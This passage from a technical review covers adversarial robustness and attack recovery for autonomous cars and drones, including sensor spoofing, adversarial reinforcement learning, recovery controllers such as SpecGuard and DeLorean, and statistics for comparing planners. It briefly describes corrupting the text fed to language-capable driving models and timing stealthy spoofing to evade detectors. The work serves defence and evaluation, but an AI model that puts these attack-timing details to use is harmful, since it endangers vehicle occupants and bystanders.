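They attribute this mainly to a shortage of normal driving in the training data. If so, mixing in trips without attacks might fix the problem, whatever the attacker does on the other trips. The best mixture seems to vary by task. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) let the attacker influence every step when training a simulated two-legged runner, because training rarely collapses on that task. The paper calls for methods that adjust the balance automatically.

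Both camps agree that a driving policy cannot learn if the attacker is too strong. ADV-0 has a setting that ranges from always choosing the most harmful traffic to choosing almost at random, and an intermediate value produced the best driving policies.

### Drones under satellite spoofing

According to *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025), adversarial training has three weaknesses against physical attacks on drones. Repeatedly generating new attacks is resource-intensive, the policy learns to handle only the attack patterns used in training, and it has no protection against a new kind of attack until someone retrains it.

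Their alternative trains a teacher network and a student network. In simulation, the teacher receives the drone's readings together with the facts of the attack, such as "satellite position, shifted 5 units west, for 10 steps". It compresses them into a short code that describes the drone's condition, and a control policy learns to fly from that code. The student then learns to produce the same code from a recent history of sensor readings alone, and replaces the teacher in flight. The history helps because a position that jumps while the accelerometer shows no movement is suspicious. Dash and colleagues report better safety than conventional methods and better results on unseen attacks, without repeated rounds of adversarial training. However, the student cannot distinguish a normal flight from an attack that leaves every reading as planned, like those on the parked robot and its base station.

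*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) keeps adversarial training but raises its difficulty gradually. The simulated drone flies to a target among moving obstacles. Its policy first trains against an attacker who controls a tenth of each command, then goes through 13 stages in which a search falsifies the drone's observations by increasing amounts.

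Training on harder stages can make a network forget what it learned in easier ones. To limit this, the program monitors the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old and new estimates in each learning update. At every stage, it sorts the errors from that stage and the one before, then averages the differences between the two sorted lists to get a distance. If the errors were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 at one stage and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7 at the next, the distance would be (0.1 + 0 + 0.3)/3, or 0.13. Training keeps this distance small so that the network's assessment of the drone's situation changes slowly. All the stages took a total of 2.35 hours on one desktop computer.

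Panda and colleagues then tested the drone against two kinds of spoofing not used in this training. When the spoofer shifted the drone's position by a constant amount, the drone reached its target on about 99% to 100% of flights. With the best of the other robust methods, it did so on 20% to 24%.

A failure in this test means that the drone ran out of its 500 steps, so the result shows that the drone kept making progress but not that it avoided the obstacles. The reward scores do not show this either, because the penalty for entering an obstacle, as printed, is largest at the obstacle's edge and falls to zero at its centre. Panda and colleagues chose the final policy from three candidates by how well they avoided obstacles. If those trials included spoofed flights, the attack was not entirely new to the method.

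The other spoofer made obstacles seem farther away, and acted only when the drone came near one. The drones generally still reached their targets, but the gradually trained policy needed up to 22% fewer steps than the best robust alternative. It also had the smallest gap between the drone's apparent and actual distance from obstacles at its closest approach. This may be partly because of its route, since the spoofer has few chances to act when a drone stays away from obstacles.

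*Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) describes a drone with several policies, each trained with a different share of its commands under attack, along with an ordinary one. A program chooses among them during operation using discounted Thompson sampling. It records how well each policy has limited the attack's effect on the drone's value estimates, giving recent results the most weight. It then draws a random guess at each policy's success rate from that record and uses the policy with the highest guess. Guesses for a policy with few recent trials vary widely, so the program still uses that policy occasionally.

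Panda and Guo report that switching between policies gave shorter paths and more conflict-free flights than using a single robust policy. Switching could also reduce the performance lost when there is no attack, because the drone can then use the ordinary policy. But an attacker could exploit this by waiting, as with planners that learn from an attacker's past actions.

### Tests of end-to-end driving models

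An end-to-end model is a single trained system that turns camera images into a path or into steering and braking, without separate software for perception and planning. Recent tests show how much protection could help such models.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two neural driving policies, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator, attacking only the cameras. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation (for example, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle). The table shows the effect of an attack that blurs the images.

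| Blurred frames | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.24 |
| 1 in 11 | 36 | 70 |
| 1 in 4 | 18 | 26.13 |
| All | 0.13 | 1.47 |

Blurring 1 frame in 11, or about two per second, lowered Transfuser's driving score as much as hitting two vehicles would have. This supports Wei and colleagues' view that a few well-placed errors are enough, although here the attacker blurred frames at regular intervals instead of choosing the moments. All the tests used a single route of 1,130 metres.

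Newer models also take in text and explain their decisions in words. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) corrupted the text given to two of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, but not the camera images, with random capitals, scrambled words and typing errors. In simulated drives based on 50 real recordings, the car's path got significantly worse in 72% of drives with the older model and 48% with the newer one. These figures count deviations, not crashes, but collisions and departures from the road also increased.

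The models' explanations gave poor warning, because the path often changed a lot when the stated reasoning changed little, and vice versa. The newer model, which had extra training by reinforcement learning, was harder to disturb. But in single-decision tests, successful attacks on the models' reasoning reduced safety more consistently in the newer model than in the older one.

Other vehicles can disrupt a car's driving without interfering with its sensors. In *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, performed notably worse when the surrounding traffic was hostile. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* that most such tests take place in simulation. They instead use recordings from real intersections, which capture real traffic but not how it would have reacted to the car's mistakes.

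None of these tests shows whether adversarial training would protect the models. Extending this training to camera images is a separate technical problem, because ADV-0's attacks would need a simulator that renders realistic images and shows how each change in a scene affects those images.

### When the training misleads

A policy can overfit to the attacker it trained against instead of learning to drive safely. The clearest sign is a robust policy that does worse than an ordinary one when the attack changes. In Panda and colleagues' test with the constant position shift, the ordinary policy beat several robust ones. Those policies had trained against other kinds of disturbance, and what they learned made them worse at reaching a target with a shifted map.

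Testing every policy against every attacker exposes overfitting, because an overfitted policy should do best against the attacker it trained with. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* makes this comparison. The table shows how often the policies crashed, averaged over six learning algorithms. The hand-written attacker follows fixed rules.

| Trained with | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 traffic | CAT traffic | Hand-written attacker |
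|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 31.0% |
| Hand-written attacker | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 27.9% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 26.1% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 21.7% |

The paper says that drivers trained with the other methods often do well against the attacks they were trained on but worse against new ones. The crash rates show little of this pattern. Drivers trained against the hand-written attacker crashed more often against it than drivers trained with CAT or ADV-0 did. All three kinds of adversarial training also reduced crashes in recorded traffic, so here the training did not make driving less safe when there was no attack. That is plausible for attackers who behave like bad drivers, since recorded traffic contains bad drivers too. It is much less likely for training against false sensor readings.

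A weak test attack makes any policy look robust. In the video-game experiments of *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), robustness collapsed once the attackers had retrained against the defended policy. Few of the vehicle studies retrain the attacker this way. Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that a simple text filter cut the success rate of attacks on the older model's overall reasoning from 84% to 43%, but they did not test attackers who knew about the filter. Wei and colleagues do not say whether they trained a new attacker for each policy they tested. The most informative test of CARRL would be to freeze the trained driver and train a new attacker against it, since the driver has already adapted to the old one.

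Scores that improve as attacks get stronger are another warning sign. In Sahu and colleagues' tests with electromagnetic interference, severe distortion sometimes did less damage than mild distortion. In three of nine settings, Interfuser scored a perfect 100 under attack, compared with 74 without one. Most of the scores are exact products of the penalties, which suggests one run per setting, so luck probably decided many of them.

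Interfuser's score of 74 illustrates another problem, which is that a vehicle can avoid violations by hardly moving. With no attack, Interfuser committed no violations but ran out of time after 74% of the route because its safety controller made it drive slowly and stop unnecessarily. Transfuser is an extreme case. Under the strongest continuous interference, it covered 0.263% of the route, or about 3 metres, also without a violation, so a ranking based on violations alone would place it among the safest drivers in the study.

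This is harder to see when a study reports success and collision rates but not the share of trips that ended in neither. Under continuous attack, CARRL had 26.83% fewer collisions than the variant trained for such attacks, and 6.5% fewer successes. If these are percentage points, like the paper's other differences, the share of trips in which the car neither crashed nor finished the turn was about 33 points higher for CARRL. Such a trip ends in a simulator when the time runs out, but on a road the car would still be waiting at the junction, or stopped in the middle of it with traffic coming.

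## Continuing the mission after an attack is detected

Stopping whenever the intrusion detector raises an alarm may prevent one accident but risks causing another, for example if the car stops in the middle of a junction. By the time the alarm is raised, the attack has already had some time to take effect, and the planner has to determine which sensors are unreliable, where the vehicle is, and whether to continue, slow down, change route or stop.

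### How far the vehicle travels before the alarm

Suppose a car is driving at 15 metres per second and its detector needs 0.4 seconds to notice false readings. The car travels 15 × 0.4 = 6 metres on false data before it can begin to respond, so the plan made before the alarm must already include those 6 metres as margin.

A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 15²/10 = 22.5 metres to stop from 15 metres per second. If an attacker hides a stationary obstacle 28 metres ahead, a car that brakes immediately stops with 5.5 metres to spare. After the 0.4-second delay, 22 metres remain, and the car hits the obstacle at about 2 metres per second. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, it hits at 13 metres per second. If the false readings instead turn the car 10 degrees off course, it drifts sideways by about 1 metre in 0.4 seconds and 3.9 metres in 1.5 seconds.

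Stealthy attacks take longer to detect but do less harm per second. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022) found in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* that a stealthy attack on satellite positioning alone could escape detection for 15 to 18 seconds on their drones and rovers. In one simulation, a slowly growing error moved a drone 3.28 metres off its path in 15 seconds. The margin therefore has to cover the largest deviation that any attack can cause before it is detected, and the attack that takes longest to detect may not be the one that causes it.

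### When stopping is the dangerous choice

*Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024) defines recovery as restoring a desirable physical state, such as being parked on the shoulder of the road, not just being stationary. In *Fast Attack Recovery for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhang, Burbano and colleagues describe an attack that makes a car swerve towards oncoming traffic. Returning to its lane would avoid a head-on collision, but pulling onto the shoulder would also keep the car behind from hitting it.

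A drone that lands at once may come down somewhere dangerous or, as Dash and colleagues point out, fall into the attacker's hands. If every alarm makes the drone land, an attacker can bring it down at a chosen spot with a crude, easily detected attack. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' LiDAR example, the car brakes for a fake vehicle only if its tracker and predictor process that vehicle as real. If the car stopped at every alarm, false data that triggered an alarm would be enough to stop it.

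Slowing down is often a good compromise. At 7.5 metres per second, the vehicle travels 3 metres during a 0.4-second delay, compared with 6 metres at 15 metres per second, and its braking distance falls to 5.6 metres. Continuing makes sense if the remaining sensors are good enough for the route, and a detour makes sense if it offers better landmarks or more room for error.

Stopping requires a safe place within reach. Cardenas (2024), in *Request for Information on the National Cyber-Physical Systems Resilience Plan*, warns that recovery methods with preset safe areas fail if nobody has loaded those areas or if they are no longer safe. He proposes that an AI agent use a drone's camera images to choose its landing site. That would expose the choice to other attacks, such as the printed signs that led a simulated drone to prefer a crowded roof.

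### Which sensors to distrust

The simplest response is to ignore every sensor and steer by prediction alone. Dash and colleagues tried this on a real drone, using a recovery controller from Zhang, Lu and colleagues' *Real-time Attack-recovery for Cyber-physical Systems Using Linear-quadratic Regulator*. The attack affected only the satellite receiver and accelerometer, but the controller also discarded the good height readings. The drone climbed to 18 metres instead of 10, and later landed 15 metres from its destination.

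Dash and colleagues' own system, DeLorean, tries to identify which sensors are giving false readings. It measures how much each quantity, such as position or heading, changes between readings. A change is suspicious if it exceeds the median change in attack-free missions plus three standard deviations. If two successive changes are suspicious, DeLorean stops using the sensor responsible. In a flight like the one above, the drone strayed by at most 1.5 metres during the first attack and landed at its destination.

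In simulation, DeLorean identified the attacked sensors in every attack on one or two kinds of sensor, and in 90% of attacks on three or four. Three methods that compared readings with predictions averaged 56% to 62.5%. However, DeLorean's rule detects jumps. One drone's threshold for a change in position was 3.4 metres, so the rule seems unlikely to identify a receiver whose error grows by a few centimetres per reading.

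### Estimating the state without them

State reconstruction starts from the last trusted state and uses a model of the vehicle to predict its current state from the commands sent since then. Readings from sensors unaffected by the attack replace the model's predictions wherever possible.

For example, if a car has driven straight at a commanded 15 metres per second for the 10 seconds since its last trusted position, the model places it 150 metres beyond that position. If its true speed was 2% higher, the estimate is 3 metres short, and the error grows by 0.3 metres every second. A reliable speed sensor would remove most of this error.

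The starting state must also predate the attack. DeLorean records states in windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds, depending on the vehicle. When the alarm sounds, it discards the current window and starts from the previous one. The window is longer than the longest detection delay, but the previous window can still contain corrupted data, because an attack can begin late in one window and set off the alarm early in the next. This seems to have happened in the simulation with the slowly growing error, where the attack ran from 10 to 25 seconds into the flight and the windows were 15.5 seconds long. The drone still recovered because the recorded error was small. It would be safer to always start from a state older than the longest detection delay.

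### SpecGuard: mission rules as rewards

A vehicle can recover from an attack and still break the rules of its mission. In one simulation, an earlier recovery method saved a drone from crashing but left it flying at 15 metres, below its 25-metre minimum. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) trains a recovery policy that takes such rules into account.

They write twelve requirements in signal temporal logic, including staying at least 5 metres from obstacles, leaving the planned path by no more than 10 metres, flying between 10 and 20 metres high, and reaching each waypoint in time. Each requirement becomes a reward that reflects how well the vehicle is meeting it. For a distance d from the nearest obstacle, the reward is

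1 if d > 5, and 2/(1 + e^(−k(d − 5))) − 1 if d < 5

where k sets how steeply the reward changes. For a deviation x from the path, it is

1/(1 + e^(k(x − 10))) if x < 10, and 0 if x > 10

The policy learns to maximise the sum of the rewards. Suppose k is 1 and a drone is 4 metres from a building and 5 metres off its path. Its rewards are −0.46 for the building and 0.99 for the path, a total of 0.53. If it swerves until it is 6 metres from the building and 9 metres off its path, the total rises to 1 + 0.73 = 1.73. If it had to swerve 11 metres off its path, the total would be 1, so avoiding the building still scores better even though it breaks the path rule.

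Policies trained with a reward of 1 for meeting a rule and 0 for breaking it committed about 25% of the possible violations even without an attack, while policies trained with the graded rewards committed none.

The policy trains in simulation. It first learns to follow the rules without attacks, then trains against an attacker that chooses which sensor to target and the size and duration of the error. The attacker receives a higher reward for attacks that are disruptive, hard to detect and timed for risky moments. State reconstruction, taken from DeLorean, keeps the errors that reach the policy small. Without it, the policy would have to learn to handle satellite-based position readings that are wrong by up to 50 metres.

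Dash and colleagues built one version that controls the vehicle all the time and one that takes over only after an alarm. The second version took about 5 hours to train instead of 20, recovered three times faster and broke slightly fewer rules, so the team used it for the remaining tests.

SpecGuard is a method for continuing the mission, since its requirements include a minimum speed of 5 metres per second and a stalled vehicle counts as a failed recovery. To make the vehicle pull over instead, a designer would have to change the rules and retrain the policy.

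### How well SpecGuard recovered

The main tests consisted of more than 18,000 missions by a simulated drone and a simulated rover in ten environments, from suburbs to a factory. For each attack, the researchers used software to falsify the readings of one of six kinds of sensor: satellite receiver, gyroscope, accelerometer, magnetometer, barometer or optical flow sensor, which tracks motion from images. A recovery counted as successful if the vehicle came within 5 metres of its last waypoint without crashing or stalling.

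SpecGuard recovered the vehicle in 92.1% of missions under open attacks, which inject large errors at once, compared with 37.5% to 46% for five earlier techniques. It prevented 86.5% of the rule violations the attacks were meant to cause (the paper's introduction gives 87.5%). The table shows the results under stealthy attacks. SSR and UnRocker correct the sensor readings, while FTC and PID-Piper correct the commands.

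| Technique | Missions recovered | Intended violations that occurred |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard | 90.4% | 14.8% |
| DeLorean | 43% | 69.5% |
| PID-Piper | 39.75% | 70% |
| SSR | 35% | 81% |
| UnRocker | 17% | 86% |
| FTC | 17% | 90% |

In its original tests, DeLorean recovered every vehicle from single-sensor attacks, but those tests had no obstacles and allowed an error of 10 metres at the destination. In the new tests, 81% of its failures under open attacks were collisions. The comparison may also understate what DeLorean can do, because the SpecGuard paper describes it as returning control to the vehicle's ordinary controller, whereas the original study paired it with a special recovery controller.

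SpecGuard caused no collisions. When it failed, the vehicle ended its mission too far from the target, for example 7 metres away because obstacles surrounded the landing point. Without the learned policy, recovery fell to 45.8%, and without state reconstruction, violations rose to 67.9%. When an attack falsified the satellite receiver and gyroscope readings together, 24% of missions broke a rule.

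On real vehicles, SpecGuard recovered a drone in 18 of 20 missions and a rover in all 20, again with errors added in software. The drone result is consistent with a true success rate from about 68% to 99%. SpecGuard increased processor time by 13.66% on the rover and 15.33% on the drone, about twice as much as DeLorean did.

### Steering to a safe place with a model

Zhang and colleagues' method uses equations for the vehicle's motion, rather than a learned policy, to find the commands most likely to bring the vehicle into a target area, such as the shoulder of the road. The area must be a strip between two parallel boundaries.

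At each step, the program approximates the motion with a linear model and describes the vehicle's uncertain position with a bell curve. Commands move the curve's centre, but its width depends only on noise and the number of steps. For each number of steps up to a limit, the program therefore only has to bring the centre as close as possible to the middle of the strip. It then compares the probabilities for the different numbers of steps.

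Suppose the strip is 0.4 metres wide. In 20 steps, the centre of the curve can reach only the edge of the strip, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, so the probability of being inside is 50%. In 30 steps, it can reach the middle, the standard deviation is 0.15 metres and the probability is 82%. In 50 steps, the standard deviation grows to 0.2 metres and the probability falls to 68%. The program chooses 30 steps, applies the first command and recalculates.

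The tests assumed that the attack was detected 1.5 seconds after it began. With no usable sensors, the method succeeded in 80% of runs with a simulated drone, 100% with a simulated car and 80% with a small real vehicle. When it was given information about which sensors were good, it succeeded in every run. A comparison method that replaced the false readings with predictions never succeeded on the real vehicle, which stopped in the middle of the lane because the software calculated that the vehicle had already reached the shoulder. Each decision took about 8 milliseconds on that vehicle, which needed a new command every 100 milliseconds.

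These success rates cannot be compared with SpecGuard's, because reaching a shoulder is a different task from finishing a mission. The model-based method provably finds the highest probability of success for a linear model with bell-shaped noise, and a designer can change the target without retraining. But it does not check for obstacles, so a car could hit another vehicle while crossing to the shoulder. SpecGuard accounts for obstacles but has no proof that its probability of success is the highest possible.

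### A controller that needs no alarm

The SpecGuard team's next system, ARMOR, is the teacher-and-student drone controller described earlier. It is always active, so it needs no alarm or change of controller. Dash and colleagues report an average success rate of 88% in simulation across attacks on five kinds of sensor, compared with 83% for adversarial training. Under stealthy attacks, the rates were 80.7% and 63.2%.

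The advantage was larger for unfamiliar attacks. After training only on false satellite positions, ARMOR succeeded in 60% of flights with false gyroscope readings, while the adversarially trained policy never did. ARMOR's success rate fell to 50% when the accelerometer readings were false too. These tests used one simulated drone. The reward had no terms for geofences or altitude limits, so ARMOR does not replace SpecGuard's handling of mission rules.

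### False alarms and attacks that resume

A false alarm ends the mission if the drone responds by landing, but it may take only a few extra seconds if the drone continues on its good sensors. In 20 simulated flights in wind without an attack, DeLorean started one unnecessary recovery, compared with three or four for other methods, and the average delay was about 1% instead of more than 10%. Zhang and colleagues' simulated drone always returned to its intended height after a false alarm. With a mild response, the designer can therefore use a more sensitive detector despite its extra false alarms. That detector finds attacks sooner, so the plan can leave a smaller margin.

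An attacker may still benefit from causing repeated alarms. On real vehicles under attack, DeLorean increased battery use by 14% to 22%, which could drain the reserve a drone needs to get home.

SpecGuard returns control to the ordinary controller when the detector indicates that the attack has ended, so an attacker who pauses and resumes gets a new detection delay each time. With a delay of 0.4 seconds at 15 metres per second, the vehicle travels 6 metres on false data after each restart, or 30 metres over five restarts, and the plan must restore its 6-metre margin before each one. DeLorean coped with two separate attacks in one flight and with an intermittent stealthy attack that moved a simulated drone 2.1 metres off course, but neither test covered an attacker who times each restart to follow the return of control.

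*Control Barrier Function based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees* (2022) leaves the problem of estimating when an attack has stopped to future work. One precaution is to wait until the suspect sensor has agreed with the others for longer than the longest detection delay. But if that sensor is the only source of position, the position estimate gets worse during the wait. For the car with a 2% speed error, waiting 18 seconds would add 5.4 metres of error. Conditions can also change during recovery, and CySER's *Cyber-physical system recovery from sensor attacks* (2025) lists how to stay safe through such a change as an open question.

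Another option is to move out of the attacker's reach. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* looks for recovery paths on which the attacker cannot interfere again. Such a path may not exist, but for some attacks the vehicle only has to keep driving. If a fixed spoofer has a range of 200 metres, as in DeLorean's tests, a car that stops beside it remains under attack, but one that keeps driving straight at 15 metres per second leaves its range within 27 seconds.

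## Testing the planner against standard stochastic planning

A security-aware planner is worth installing in place of a standard stochastic planner only if the missions it saves under attack make up for the ones it loses when nobody attacks. A test that measures only how well the vehicle withstands attacks can't show whether they do.

### Four conditions

A useful comparison runs each planner both with and without an attack. It yields two figures: the no-attack cost, which is the performance the security-aware planner gives up when nobody attacks, and its gain under attack. In the two-route example, where the standard planner takes the short route and the security-aware planner the long one, the no-attack cost is 0.903 − 0.833 = 0.070. If the attacker strikes at every step, the gain is 0.531 − 0.040 = 0.491. A fair test of real planners could go as follows:

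1. Give every planner the same map, vehicle model, training data and computing time.
2. Freeze each finished planner and develop a new attacker against it, with the same limits and the same effort each time.
3. Use the same starting points and random seeds for every planner, so that each one meets the same gusts and traffic.
4. Record whether each run ended in success, a collision or neither, how long it took, and how much computing each decision needed.
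5. Choose the main measure and the number of runs before seeing any results.

Step 2 matters because planners have different weaknesses. In *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), two driving planners each had a failure rate of 51.43% in hostile simulated traffic. The rule-based planner kept rigidly to its lane and was hit mainly from the side by vehicles cutting in, while the other's collisions followed a different pattern. An attacker who had practised only on the rule-based planner might have made the other look safer than it was.

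*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) provides similar evidence from training. Training on hostile traffic scenes tailored to each planner cut SparseDrive's collision rate from 28.0% to 12.2% and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 19.2%. Untailored hostile scenes also helped SparseDrive but left DiffusionDrive at 38.8%. Yet in a test with replayed traffic that could not react to the car, DiffusionDrive had its best collision rate after training on the untailored scenes. Testing the planner therefore requires traffic that reacts to the vehicle.

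Testing a planner with random noise does not show how well it will withstand an attack. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) tested a planner that pushes a simulated block to the position shown in a goal image. An attack that changed each pixel of that image by at most 4/255 cut the success rate from 87.0% to 32.3%. Random noise twice as strong had no effect.

A fair comparison at equal computing time is hard to arrange because the result can depend on when the programs stop. In Niu and Clark's patrol example, the security-aware policy had a higher violation cost than the standard one from the second to the sixth round of calculation, and a lower cost only later. Stopping both programs after five rounds would have wrongly favored the standard policy.

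More computation can also make a standard planner perform worse. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2026) simulated a taxi fleet in which some vehicles reported false positions, were assigned pickups and never made them. A planner that simulated the fleet's future could do worse than the simple assignment rule it was meant to improve, because its simulations assumed those vehicles would make their pickups. It outperformed the rule again once a monitor had removed them. A simple planner is therefore worth including in the comparison alongside a sophisticated one.

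Success rates alone can miss how much a defence reduces performance when there is no attack. The secure trajectory past a base station took about two and a half times as long as the fastest one, and CARRL was 15% slower but succeeded just as often. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for robots, recommends reporting false stops, delays and how often the defence intervenes, along with the success rate without an attack.

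### Caution or a model of the attacker?

The security-aware planner may outperform the standard one only because it keeps farther from hazards. Comparing it with a third planner, based on a robust MDP, can test this, because the third planner is also cautious but doesn't model an attacker with a budget, a memory or a need to hide.

In the two-route example, a robust MDP whose sets include the effects of an attack also takes the long route. All the benefit there comes from caution. The result is different for a robot that has to choose between these two routes:

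- The direct route has one risky step, which the robot survives with probability 0.95 normally and 0.3 under attack.
- The indirect route has three risky steps, each with a survival probability of 0.95 normally and 0.5 under attack.

Suppose the attacker can strike only once per trip. The standard planner takes the direct route, which has a worst-case success probability of 0.3. The robust MDP also takes the direct route, because it allows for an attack at every step and so calculates only 0.5³ = 0.125 for the indirect route. A planner that models the attacker's budget calculates 0.95² × 0.5 = 0.451 for the indirect route and takes it. In this example, the robust MDP does no better than the standard planner, while modelling the attacker's budget raises the worst-case success probability from 30% to 45%.

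The result depends heavily on the robust planner's uncertainty sets, so a thorough test would include two versions of that planner. One would use sets estimated from attack-free trips, to show how much protection ordinary caution provides. The other would use sets wide enough to include every possible attack, to show what a model of the attacker adds beyond that.

When several policies have the same worst case, the tie-breaking rule of Abate and colleagues can help to avoid a needless no-attack cost.

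*Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* compares a standard planner, a robust planner with fixed sets and a robust planner that narrows its sets during the mission. In simulation, the third planner starts by allowing for every known type of threat at each location, then rules out types that do not fit the aircraft's observations. It earned higher rewards than the other two, and enemy sensors exposed the aircraft less often. The study shows the value of learning about threats, but not of anticipating an opponent, because the threats in this model make no choices.

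### Niu and Clark's drone

Niu and Clark's delivery drone example compares the two kinds of planner most directly. The table gives the drone's probability of completing its mission under attack for each of the eight starting cells on the 400-cell map.

| Start | Security-aware | Standard | Difference | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 8) | 0.6684 | 0.3619 | 0.3065 | 84.69% |
| (8, 8) | 0.6028 | 0.3182 | 0.2846 | 89.44% |
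| (13, 8) | 0.5915 | 0.2878 | 0.3037 | 105.52% |
| (14, 8) | 0.4893 | 0.1701 | 0.3192 | 187.65% |
| (7, 13) | 0.8981 | 0.6146 | 0.2835 | 46.13% |
| (8, 13) | 0.7126 | 0.5112 | 0.2014 | 39.40% |
| (13, 13) | 0.6684 | 0.3619 | 0.3065 | 84.69% |
| (14, 13) | 0.6028 | 0.3182 | 0.2846 | 89.44% |

Niu and Clark report an average improvement of 90.87%, which is the mean of the relative gains in the last column. In absolute terms, the average success probability rises from 0.368 to 0.654, or about 29 more completed missions in every 100. The relative gains vary so much mainly because the standard planner's success rate varies. From (14, 8), the drone's success rate rises by 32 percentage points from only 17%, a relative gain of 188%.

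For both planners, the last two rows match the first two rows to four decimal places. This might be due to the layout of the map or a copying error, so it is safer to count six separate results than eight.

In the patrol task, the average violation cost was 23.90 for the security-aware policy and 40.52 for the standard one. With a cost of 20 per violation, that is about 1.2 violations per patrol round instead of 2.0. The reduction is (40.52 − 23.90)/40.52 = 41%, although Niu and Clark give it as 28.67%.

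The program calculated all these probabilities from the model, so they don't depend on the luck of individual flights, but they do depend on transition probabilities that the program estimated by simulation. The product game for the deliveries had 2,000 states and 41,700 transitions and took 80 seconds to build on a laptop. The patrol game took 72 seconds. Niu and Clark give no times for the standard planner, so the extra computing time is unknown.

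They also give no success probabilities without an attack. Bozkurt and colleagues' security experiments include no standard planner, but adding one would be fairly easy. They could train the robot with an attacker who never acts, freeze the robot's policy, and then train an active attacker against it.

### The break-even probability

Let c be the no-attack cost, g the gain under attack, and p the probability that a trip comes under attack. The security-aware planner completes more missions overall if p × g is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means

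p > c / (c + g)

For the two routes, c is 0.0695 and g is 0.4914, so the break-even probability is 0.0695/0.5609, or about 12.4%. At that probability, both planners complete about 80% of their trips. An attack on one trip in eight would be very unusual for most delivery robots, so the operator should usually keep the standard planner if every failed trip is equally bad.

The break-even probability is lower if failures under attack are worse than ordinary ones, for example because the attacker steals the cargo. If they are ten times as bad, g counts ten times as much and the break-even probability falls to 1.4%. A weaker attacker can also lower the break-even probability, which is 10.7% if the attacker can strike only once per trip.

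This calculation assumes p is the same for both planners, but attackers may prefer vehicles that are easy to divert. If 20% of trips came under attack with the standard planner but only 5% with the security-aware one, the success rates would be 73% and 82%. An operator who looked only at the 5% attack rate after switching might wrongly conclude that the new planner was unnecessary.

Niu and Clark's results put an upper limit on c, though they do not include its value. If the attacker can choose to leave a command unchanged, the security-aware policy must do at least as well without an attack as in the worst case. From (7, 13), it therefore succeeds with probability at least 0.8981. No planner's success probability can exceed 1, so c is at most 0.1019 and the break-even probability is at most 0.1019/(0.1019 + 0.2835), or 26%. From (14, 8), the same reasoning gives a limit of 62%, which is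 too high to be much use. The real break-even points could be far lower. For example, with the average gain of 0.286 and a c of one percentage point, the break-even probability would be 3.4%.

### How many runs are enough?

When a test counts simulated or real trips, chance can hide a difference between planners or create one. The usual standard allows a 5% risk of reporting a difference that does not exist, and requires an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For two planners with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs each planner needs is about

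n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With collision rates of 3% and 5%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0766/0.0004, or about 1,500 runs per planner. The next table applies it to other cases.

| Comparison | Rates | Runs per planner |
|---|---|---|
| Two routes, success under attack | 4% and 53% | About 10 |
| Two routes, success without attack | 90% and 83% | About 370 |
| Collisions | 3% and 5% | About 1,500 |
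| Collisions | 0.3% and 0.5% | About 15,600 |

For the two routes, about ten runs are enough to detect the gain under attack, but detecting the loss when there is no attack takes nearly forty times as many. A small study can easily show that a planner resists attacks without showing how much performance it loses when there are none.

With 200 runs per planner, a test has only about a 17% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 3% and 5%. With 500, the chance is about 37%. Even if a car completes 200 left turns without a collision, its true collision rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or one crash every 67 turns.

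Using the same random seeds for every planner somewhat reduces the number of runs needed. *Spoofing the Latent State* compares 300 attacked runs with 300 clean runs that started identically, and reports a loss of 54.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 48.7 to 60.7). Treating the two sets as independent would widen the interval from 6.0 to about 6.5 points on either side. Pairing helps more when both versions tend to fail on the same seeds.

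For learned planners, the number of training runs can matter more than the number of test trips. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that the ordinary learning algorithm PPO had a success rate of 41.3% under a weak attack, with a standard deviation of 31.5 points. Testing one trained policy on another thousand trips would measure that policy more precisely, but would not show how well a policy from another training run would perform.

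### Recent tests with all four conditions

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* includes all four conditions. It trains a policy called IGCARL to turn left across simulated traffic while an attacker alters the policy's readings. The training resembles CARRL's, but the attacker has no budget, and an extra constraint discourages actions that the attacker's network rates as likely to cause a collision. The table gives success rates over 200 trips for IGCARL, for the ordinary algorithms PPO and SAC, and for DARRL, an earlier adversarial method.

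| Largest change to a reading | PPO | SAC | DARRL | IGCARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 41.3% | 99.2% | 97.4% | 96.0% |
| 0.03 | 3.5% | 35.4% | 57.3% | 74.5% |
| 0.05 | 1.0% | 6.5% | 68.2% | 87.2% |

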